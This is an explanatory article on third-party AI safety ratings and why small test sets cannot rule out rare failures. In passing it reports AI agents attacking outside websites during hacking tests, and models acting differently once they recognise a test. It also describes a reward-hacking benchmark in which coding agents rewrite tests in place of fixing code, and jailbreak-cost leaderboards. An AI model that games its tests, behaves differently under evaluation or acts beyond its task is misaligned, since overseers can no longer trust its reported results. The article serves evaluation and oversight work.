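# Third-party safety ratings of AI systems and their reliability for rare failures

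## What a safety rating claims, and what counts as a rare failure

A third-party safety rating is a published grade, score or rank that summarises what an outside body found about an AI system or the company behind it. This outside body, called the assessor, can be a nonprofit, a university group, a government institute or a commercial certifier. The developer is the company that builds the model, the trained program that produces the text, code or actions. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, and it is often not the developer. Miriam Vogel, head of EqualAI, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people meet AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy systems rather than build them.

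Developers test their own models and often publish some of the results in a "system card", a report released with a new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the companies with the most capable models, gives two reasons not to rely on developers' own testing alone. A developer may fail to foresee how its system will harm people outside the company, and its commercial interest in releasing the system puts pressure on the staff who have to judge whether release is safe. Publishing more would only partly help, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. So an assessor examines the evidence and everyone else gets a summary. How much can a reader conclude from that summary, especially about failures so rare that nobody saw one during testing?

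### Four things that go by the name of rating

The word covers at least four products, and they do not judge the same object.

A company grade is a judgement of an organisation's practices. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts gives developers letter grades on matters such as risk assessment, governance and openness. The institute wants to make practices visible and comparable, so that companies raise their standards to protect their reputations. The index's natural readers are therefore the public and policymakers, but buyers read the grades too. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned buyers that the grades are not certifications of how safely a given model performs in production. A developer can raise its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy without changing its model, although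 the panel also looks at some test results for the companies' models.

A model score measures how one version of a model performed on one set of tests. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure what the system can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. The two are easy to confuse. A high score on a hacking test is a warning that may lead the developer to add a safeguard, which then needs its own test. Only a behaviour score takes the form of a failure rate, which is the share of test cases in which the system did something harmful. Researchers often package such tests as a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index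 Report 2026* (2026) records growth in new safety benchmarks. Developers use the scores to decide what to fix and whether to release a model, and deployers use them to choose between models.

An audit opinion is a judgement on whether a company's claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It involves both verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training, and evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. They want auditors of the leading developers to do both, with deep access to non-public evidence, and to look at the whole organisation. A model that the developer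 runs only internally can still do harm, and a test of the model alone may miss that. They call the mistake of judging the whole by an isolated part "abstraction error".

An audit opinion should also come with an assurance level, separate from the verdict, that grades how much confidence the auditor's access and methods justify. Two auditors can both conclude that a developer keeps its safety commitments, but if one read documents that the developer selected and the other inspected systems and interviewed staff, their conclusions deserve different weight. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when changes to the model or the software around it break those conditions.

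Third-party opinions on AI safety are meant for many kinds of reader. A company's board would see the full report, as would a regulator in some cases, while outsiders would see a redacted version. Deployers could rely on a shared assessment instead of each trying to examine the model alone. Insurers, some of whom exclude AI-related harm from their policies, need standardised information before they can set a price. But Brundage and colleagues wrote that, at the end of 2025, AI auditing in their full sense of the term did not yet exist. In September 2026, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* still reported no standard for what a rigorous audit entails.

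A certificate states that a system or company meets a named standard. The main example here is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the arrangements an organisation uses to govern its own use or development of AI. After a successful audit, the certifier BSI issues a certificate confirming that the organisation has put such a system into effect (BSI 2025). The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, so a developer and a hospital could both hold the certificate. *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance*, by another certifier, DNV, classes the standard as a tool of process governance. The certificate therefore concerns how an organisation manages its AI and does not measure how often a model misbehaves. Certifiers have their own rulebook, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers follow-up surveillance, recertification, and the suspension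 or withdrawal of a certificate, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006*. BSI markets certification to companies that must answer questions about AI governance when they bid for contracts, or that want to reassure customers, investors and partners. This account of demand is plausible, but it comes from a company that sells certification.

The four overlap in practice. An audit can end in a certificate, and an auditor can use model scores as evidence. But their results can differ without contradicting each other. One developer could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, earn a C for its practices, and sell a model that gave harmless answers to 99% of a benchmark's prompts.

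### Failure rate, rare failure and tail risk

A failure rate is the share of uses, under stated conditions, that end in a defined harmful outcome. The number is meaningful only if the use, the outcome and the conditions are all specified. A use might be one message, one conversation or one long task completed by an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself over many steps). An agent that fails once in a million steps will fail in about one task in ten thousand if each task takes a hundred steps. The outcome matters too, since a medical assistant will have a far lower rate for "a dangerous dose that reaches a patient" than for "any factual error". The conditions include who is using the system. Attackers deliberately look for failures, so a rate measured on ordinary customers may not hold for them.

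Take a failure that happens once in a million uses, in a system that people use ten million times a day. The expected number of failures is the rate times the number of uses:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 10 \text{ per day.}$$

That comes to about 3,650 a year. If the failures are independent of each other, the probability of a day with none is about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000, which is about one day in sixty years. A single deployer that accounts for a thousand of those daily uses should expect one failure in a thousand days, or nearly three years, so its staff could truthfully say that the system has never gone wrong. The developer sees ten failures a day, if it can detect them. An insurer that covers many deployers is closer to the developer's position than to that of any one client.

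A failure is rare if an ordinary number of tests will probably not reveal it. If the failure rate is $p$ and an assessor runs $n$ independent tests, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is one in a million, that chance is about 99.9% with a thousand tests and still about 90% with a hundred thousand. The assessor would need roughly 693,000 tests to have an even chance of seeing the failure at least once.

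Whether a failure counts as rare depends on the size of the test. Someone who tries fifty prompts will miss a failure that occurs once in 500 uses about nine times in ten, while someone who tries fifty thousand can expect to see it a hundred times. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a more exact form of this relation for red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke failures. For a fixed standard of evidence, Kaur derives a boundary between harms that are frequent enough for a benchmark to rule out and harms that are too rare. The boundary falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests, so ten times as many tests can rule out harms a tenth as frequent.

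Many rare failures are trivial. Tail risk is the narrower idea of expected harm that comes mostly from rare but very severe failures. Suppose a system is used ten million times a day. A mild failure occurs once in a thousand uses and costs $1, while a severe failure occurs once in a million uses and costs $10,000. The expected daily cost is $10,000 from mild failures and $100,000 from severe ones.

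| | Rate | Failures per day | Harm per day, in dollars | Expected number in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild failure | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Severe failure | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

The severe failure accounts for ten elevenths of the expected harm, and an assessor who runs a thousand tests will almost certainly not see it. If the developer eliminates the mild failure, the system will probably get a perfect test score, but the expected harm will fall by only one eleventh. Severity is usually much harder to quantify for real systems than in the table, and people's estimates for the worst outcomes differ by orders of magnitude.

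### From "rated safe" to "safe to use"

Suppose a hospital group is considering a model with a good safety rating to draft discharge notes, and the outcome it fears is a wrong dose reaching a patient. To conclude from the rating that the model is safe to use, someone at the hospital has to accept four premises, usually without writing them down.

1. The tests were numerous enough for the failure rate that matters. The hospital's own use fixes that rate, through the number of notes it will produce and the harm that a wrong dose would do. If the hospital can tolerate one such error in a million notes, then the tests have to bear on rates of one in a million.

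2. Tested behaviour matches behaviour in use. The match has to extend to the kind of request and to the software, safeguards and staff around the model, and the hospital has to be running the version that the assessor tested. It also has to survive evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, which may change what it does.

3. The assessor could see and report what mattered. Seeing depends on the time and access that the developer granted. Reporting depends on the contract between them, and on whether the assessor can afford to publish bad news about a company whose cooperation it will need again.

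4. The reader takes the grade to mean what it measures. A hospital manager who reads a high company grade as a low rate of dosing errors has added a step that the assessor never took. Financial auditors have long known a version of this problem as the "expectations gap": the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor's actual mandate is more modest.

The inference needs all four premises to hold. A million clean tests do not help if they resemble nothing that happens on a ward, nor does a realistic test if the assessor could not publish its result. Model scores are counts of what happened in tests, so they depend most visibly on the first two premises. A company grade or a management-system certificate depends more on the fourth, because the reader must infer a low failure rate from good practice without any such count.

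Even if every premise is true, the hospital still has to decide for itself how many wrong doses it would accept. If a premise is false, the model may still be safe, but the rating has not established that, and the hospital would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

### Why demand rose in autumn 2026

Knowing how far such an inference holds became more urgent in the autumn of 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* traces the change to a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside websites during tests of their hacking ability, after which the heads of leading developers committed to independent evaluation. California's governor signed two laws on assessors at around the same time. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and practitioners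 asked every leading developer to let independent assessors work inside the company. NPR reported that at the end of September, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

OpenAI cited that pledge in November when it named the first four organisations that would assess its work from inside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Several safety researchers complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was much narrower than the company had promised.

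## How company grades and model safety scores are built

Assessors can produce many safety ratings without inside access to a company, by reading what it publishes, sending it questionnaires, or testing its models. They must decide what to examine, what counts as evidence, how to score that evidence, how to combine the scores, and how much of their method to publish. Two careful assessors can make these choices differently and rank the same companies in a different order. Some of the choices also determine whether a rare failure could affect the rating at all.

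### The AI Safety Index

In the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies. It chose them mainly by the strength of their models, as ranked on the website Arena in April, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a question about a company's conduct, such as whether outside experts could test a model before release, or how much of its whistleblowing policy it publishes.

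The Risk Assessment domain covers tests that a company has carried out, while Safety Frameworks covers its written policies for dangerous capabilities. Current Harms combines benchmark results with other factors such as watermarking, privacy, military use and the company's record of safety incidents. Model scores count toward the company grade, but only as four of the nine indicators in Current Harms, which is one of six domains.

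Most of the evidence is public and comes from system cards, research papers, policy documents, interviews, journalism and benchmark results up to June 3, 2026. The institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered and the other four did not. The institute cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges trouble distinguishing a company that does little from one that discloses little. Not answering the survey lowers a company's grade both because the reviewers have less to credit and because answering is itself an indicator.

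Seven outside experts in AI research and governance read the evidence, each for the domains in their own field, and gave each company one letter per domain. They were free to weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade averages, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, with 4.3 for an A+. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. If $R_d$ is the set of reviewers who graded domain $d$, and $g_{r,d}$ is the grade from reviewer $r$, a company's overall score is

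$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{|R_d|}\sum_{r \in R_d} g_{r,d}\right).$$

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains. Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, has four indicators, while Information Sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighs the indicators within a domain evenly, each Existential Safety indicator counts for 1/24 of the overall score and each Information Sharing indicator for 1/60.

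| Company | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
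| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A C in some domain could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The published comments do show some disagreement. On Governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies also had no reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation.

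A small difference of opinion can change a company's overall letter grade. Suppose four reviewers grade a domain and one raises Anthropic from a B to an A. The domain average rises by 0.25 and Anthropic's overall score by about 0.04, from 2.66 to 2.70, the boundary for a B-. OpenAI's letter is just as sensitive. The institute's scorecard lists its 2.28 as a C, which fits a rule of rounding down, but the text of the same report lists it as a C+.

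Z.ai scores 0.01 higher overall than Alibaba Cloud, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter equals or beats Z.ai's in every domain. This can happen because of rounding, since two averages with the same letter may differ by several tenths of a point. A gap of 0.01 between companies probably means nothing. The gap of 0.65 between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic's letters are at least as good as Google DeepMind's in all six domains.

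The reviewers' comments are often more useful than the letter grades. For example, they noted that no company had run controlled trials to test whether its current flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. A deployer could act on either point, for instance by asking a supplier for the missing evidence.

A rare failure can lower a company's grade in the Index only after it has happened and become public, unless a reviewer infers the danger beforehand from weak practices. The institute added an indicator for major safety incidents in this edition, and reviewers cited lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to self-harm and deaths. The reviewers had no usage counts, so they could not calculate a failure rate or adjust for some companies having far more users than others.

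### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, has a narrower rating that covers companies' safety frameworks, and it publishes far more detail on how it reaches its scores. A framework is a company's own policy for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. They left out system cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of these and would gain an advantage.

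The researchers used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Vague commitments score lower, so "we may consider" gets less credit than "we will". One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by its own judgement of their importance and gave these four dimensions equal weight. It also published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can challenge a company's score on a specific criterion. They can't do this with the AI Safety Index, because the grades behind it are confidential.

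Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored only 54%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, so these percentages are best treated as an example of the method.

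SaferAI rates Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index rates it well below. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta described its risk modelling and post-release monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. The Index also counts research, testing and conduct. I would not treat agreement between the two ratings as independent confirmation, because the Index's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although the Index's own reviewers set the grades.

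Because SaferAI takes the documents at face value, a company with detailed promises and poor follow-through can score too high. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also gives credit for having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company can earn points for a danger threshold that is set too high to catch anything.

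The researchers neither test models nor count incidents, so this method cannot detect rare failures. It can show whether a developer has said what failure rate it would accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to take. None scored above 10% on commitments to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. The hospital therefore cannot learn from these frameworks whether its supplier aims for one severe error in a thousand uses or one in a million.

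### Gray Swan's test results

In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of model scores, held results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish the results. They keep the test items private so that the items stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking their quality. Coverage is uneven. The report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, and the one on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon has 8.

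One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. A typical case would be a coding agent that rewrites its program's test instead of fixing the program. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has scored 20 models this way. Among the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

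A reader needs to know the number of runs as well as the number of scenarios to interpret the 0.8%. It would mean two cases of cheating in 250 runs if each scenario was run ten times, or twenty in 2,500 if each was run a hundred times, and the larger sample would make the result much less uncertain.

The average can also conceal where the cheating happened. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario gets the same score as one that cheats in 20% of runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24:

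$$\frac{20\% + 24 \times 0\%}{25} = 0.8\%.$$

A deployer whose work resembles that one scenario should expect cheating in a fifth of its tasks. A buyer would therefore learn more from the results for each scenario than from a more precise average.

A benchmark of this size can detect cheating that happens once in a few hundred runs, but it will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million. Running the same 25 scenarios more times would help only if at least one of them can trigger the failure.

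Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse use a different unit, the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra this was 1.4% in the chemical test and 2.9% in the biological one. For Gemini 4 Neon the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. A low chance per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, fifty of them at 1.4% each would give

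$$1-(1-0.014)^{50} \approx 0.51,$$

or about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban the user long before the fiftieth, so this is only an illustration of how much the choice of unit matters.

Gray Swan's largest samples come from public competitions, in which it pays people to break models. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Spread evenly over 26 models, that is about 220,000 messages per model. If those messages were independent, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would have had an almost 90% chance of appearing at least once.

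That makes the competition more likely than the other ratings in this section to detect a rare failure. But it detects only the kinds of failure that participants try to cause, and their success rate cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary customers would encounter those failures.

### The cost of defeating a safeguard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, rates models by the estimated cost of a successful attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models that FAR.AI tested under identical conditions. Its software automatically combined known attack elements and sent several hundred thousand prompts. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI calls it universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks. A model's score is the estimated amount an attacker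 with the same software would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough for the cyber domain alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on that unsuccessful search, it estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

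A price is easier to interpret than a percentage because readers can compare it with what an attacker might plausibly spend. But it depends heavily on who the attacker is, and the headline figures are for one with little skill who makes little effort. For some models, people with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI warns that a good result doesn't certify that a model is safe, because it tested only a selection of attacks and the figures apply to someone who uses its tools.

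The leaderboard excludes rare failures by design. If an attack gets a model to give away something dangerous only once in ten thousand tries, it falls far short of the three-quarters threshold and does not count. I think this is a sensible way to measure misuse, because a serious attacker wants a method that works repeatedly. But it means a model can rank first and still have any number of occasional failures.

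### AILuminate's grade boundaries

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives AI systems one of five grades based on how many of their answers are harmful. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has about 12,000 hidden English prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard, and a similar number that developers can use for practice. To get the top grade, Excellent, a system must give harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts. The other four grades are relative to a reference system built from openly available models. A system is Very Good if it gives fewer than half as many harmful answers as the reference, Good up to one and a half times as many, Fair up to three times as many, and Poor beyond that.

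Most of the grades are relative to a reference system. If the reference gives harmful answers to 2% of the prompts, a system that does so for 0.9%, or 108 prompts in the hidden set, can be graded Very Good. If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference, the same system could drop to Good without any change in its behaviour.

The grade of Excellent has an absolute limit of 0.1% harmful answers, or twelve in 12,000. AILuminate relies on automated judges, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand would reach that limit even if the system gave no harmful answers. A judge that missed some harmful answers could let a worse system earn the grade.

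A failure that occurs once in a million prompts would appear, on average, 0.012 times in the hidden set, so AILuminate cannot distinguish a system with such a failure from one without it. The prompts are also deliberately hazardous, so a 0.1% failure rate in the test does not imply a 0.1% rate in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced a test of how AI systems perform under attack. Its main result, the Resilience Gap, is the difference between a system's performance on the ordinary benchmark and its performance when testers repeat the benchmark with publicly known jailbreaks. The gap is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A system that goes from 1% harmful answers to 11% has a gap of ten percentage points, and a system that goes from 20% to 25% has a gap of five, but the second is more dangerous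 both before and after the attack. The gap also doesn't help with rare failures, because testers have to observe enough failures to estimate both rates.

### How the method of combining grades can reverse a ranking

Suppose that company A gets 3.0 in five domains and 0 in the sixth, while company B gets 2.0 in all six. With the method of the AI Safety Index, A's overall score is

$$\frac{5 \times 3.0 + 0}{6} = 2.5,$$

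and A beats B by half a point. Whether it should depends on what the zero stands for. If the sixth domain is publishing reports, then a buyer may well prefer A. If it is protection against help with biological weapons, five Bs elsewhere are not much of a consolation.

Other scoring rules can rank B above A. If the overall grade is the lowest domain grade, A gets 0 and B gets 2.0. If the overall grade is a weighted average and the failed domain has a share $w$ of the total weight, A scores $3(1-w)$, which is below B's 2.0 when $w$ is greater than one third. To reach that point, the failed domain would have to count more than two and a half times as much as each of the others.

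An assessor could also account for severity by estimating expected harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a grade of 3.0 means a 1% chance of a failure in that domain each year, 2.0 means 2%, and 0 means 4%. If a failure costs $1 million in any domain, A's expected harm is $90,000 a year and B's is $120,000, so A still does better. If a failure in the sixth domain costs $10 million instead, A's expected harm rises to $450,000 and B's to $300,000, so B does better.

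| Rule | Company A | Company B | Better rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 | 2.0 | A |
| Median | 3.0 | 2.0 | A |
| Lowest grade | 0 | 2.0 | B |
| Average, sixth domain counted three times | 1.88 | 2.0 | B |
| Expected harm, equal costs | $90,000 | $120,000 | A |
| Expected harm, sixth domain ten times as costly | $450,000 | $300,000 | B |

In this example, severity works like a weight, and the order changes at the same factor of two and a half. A catastrophic failure can do far more than two and a half times the harm of an ordinary one. If the chance of failure rises steeply as a grade approaches F, B can rank higher even when all failures are equally harmful.

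Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher in SaferAI's ratings depends as much on how the scores are combined as on the companies' framework documents. On the four dimensions, Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49%, and OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35%. With equal weights, Anthropic leads by one point because of its score on the last dimension, governance. OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32% if governance counted half as much as each of the other dimensions, and by 28% to 21% if each company were rated by its lowest score.

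The top of the AI Safety Index ranking depends less on how the domain grades are combined, because Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would still come first, tied on a D+, followed by Google DeepMind on a D. But the other six companies would all get an F, because each has an F in Existential Safety, and Meta would lose its clear lead over Mistral. Using the lowest grade makes sense when one weakness is enough to cause a disaster. However, it discards most of the evidence and makes the result depend on a single grade, which may be the one the reviewers disagreed on most.

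An average makes sense only if strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Two channels for reporting problems may compensate for each other in this way, but a good whistleblowing policy does not make up for a weak safeguard against biological misuse. I would want any rating that averages such things to cap the overall result when a critical domain gets a failing grade. Someone would have to decide which domains are critical, but an assessor who weights all domains equally has already made a decision about their relative importance.

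Weighting by expected harm would be better still, but the inputs are not available. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. An assessor who wanted to weigh rare and severe failures properly would have to estimate both.

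## What a clean test record proves about a rare failure

Tests for a rare failure usually end in a clean record, meaning that nobody observed a failure. A hospital that wants to rely on such a record has to know how low a failure rate the record supports. That depends mostly on the number of tests, assuming for now that the tests resemble real use and that the scorer recognises a failure.

### The rule of three

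The chance of a clean record in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the failure rate. To get from this to a limit on $p$, the assessor asks which failure rates would have made the clean record surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound, which is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

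Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

Two thousand clean tests therefore leave a failure rate as high as 0.15% possible, or one failure in 667 uses. For a system that people use ten million times a day, that would be 15,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes just under three million clean tests. If one test failed, the assessor would need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure, to support the same bound. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

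The 95% is a property of the method. If a system's true failure rate is at or above the bound, an assessor who always applies the rule will wrongly place it below the bound at most 5% of the time. The chance that one particular system is below the bound also depends on what else the assessor knows, so it need not be 95%. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate, which after 2,000 clean tests could be 0.1%, one in a billion or zero. Chang (2026) makes the general point in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that a finite clean run can justify the claim that a rate is below some small number, but never that it is zero.

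The rule became well known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues asked surgeons to apply it whenever they read a report of zero complications. A surgeon who has done thirty operations without a disaster can rule out only a risk above roughly one in ten.

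The rule also assumes that the assessor chose the number of tests beforehand and counted every result. Developers often work differently. They test, find a failure, fix it and start again. Take a system that fails once in 1,000 uses and a run of 2,995 tests, which it has a 5% chance of passing. If the fixes do nothing, the chance that at least one of ten runs comes back clean is 40%. So a reader needs to know about the discarded runs as well as the final one. (There are statistical methods that remain valid when the results decide when testing stops, but they need more data for the same bound.)

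### False certification

A false certification is a clean record produced by a system whose failure rate is in fact unacceptable. Its probability is again $(1-p)^n$, with the unacceptable rate as $p$. Kaur calculated it for tests of different sizes:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
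| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. A system that does harm once in 1,000 prompts is more likely than not to get through AdvBench without a failure, while one that does harm once in 100 prompts almost never will. To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, an assessor needs 299 prompts if the harm occurs once in 100 prompts and 2,995 if it occurs once in 1,000. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, but none has 2,995.

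The 59.4% is the probability that a system that fails once in 1,000 uses gets a clean record, not the probability that a system with a clean record is unsafe. Suppose an assessor gives 520 prompts to each of a hundred systems, of which ten fail once in 1,000 uses and ninety never fail. All ninety get a clean record, and so do about six of the other ten. A buyer who picks a system with a clean record then has a 6% chance of getting one that fails, compared with 10% before the test. If the ten failed once in 100 uses instead, the buyer's chance of getting one would fall from 10% to 0.06%.

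Ranking two systems takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that an assessor needs about 3,680 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 0.5% failure rate and a 1% failure rate. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. This matters for published scores because readers mostly use them to compare models.

### How far a clean record should change an opinion

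A likelihood ratio generalizes the example of the hundred systems. It is the probability of a test result if the system is dangerous, divided by the probability of that result if the system is acceptable. The odds that the system is dangerous after the test are the odds before it, multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Kaur compares a dangerous system, with failure rate $p_u$, to one that fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is then

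$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_u/2}\right)^n.$$

With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of one in 1,000, this ratio is 0.77. Someone who gave the system a 50% chance of being dangerous should lower that to 44% after a clean record. With a dangerous rate of one in 100, the ratio is 0.07 and the 50% should fall to 7%. A clean record of ordinary size is therefore strong evidence about common harms, and Kaur presents this as a correction to critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

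A single observed failure shifts the odds of danger more than a clean record does. At a dangerous rate of one in 1,000, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies those odds by 1.54. As the harm gets rarer, this factor approaches 2, while the factor for a clean record approaches 1. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, 520 clean prompts lower the odds by about a quarter of a percent, and one failure nearly doubles them.

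For harms more frequent than about one in 750, Kaur finds that a clean record on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct, but it does not justify ignoring the failure. At a rate of one in 100, the dangerous system is expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable one two or three times. A single failure is therefore also evidence for the acceptable system, though weaker evidence than a clean record. This comparison may not be relevant for a catastrophic outcome, because a failure that an assessor can reproduce shows that the system is capable of it, and no number of clean tests can rule that out.

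From the same formula, Kaur derives the number of clean tests that an assessor needs before making a claim of a given strength:

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Chance of false certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
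| Odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

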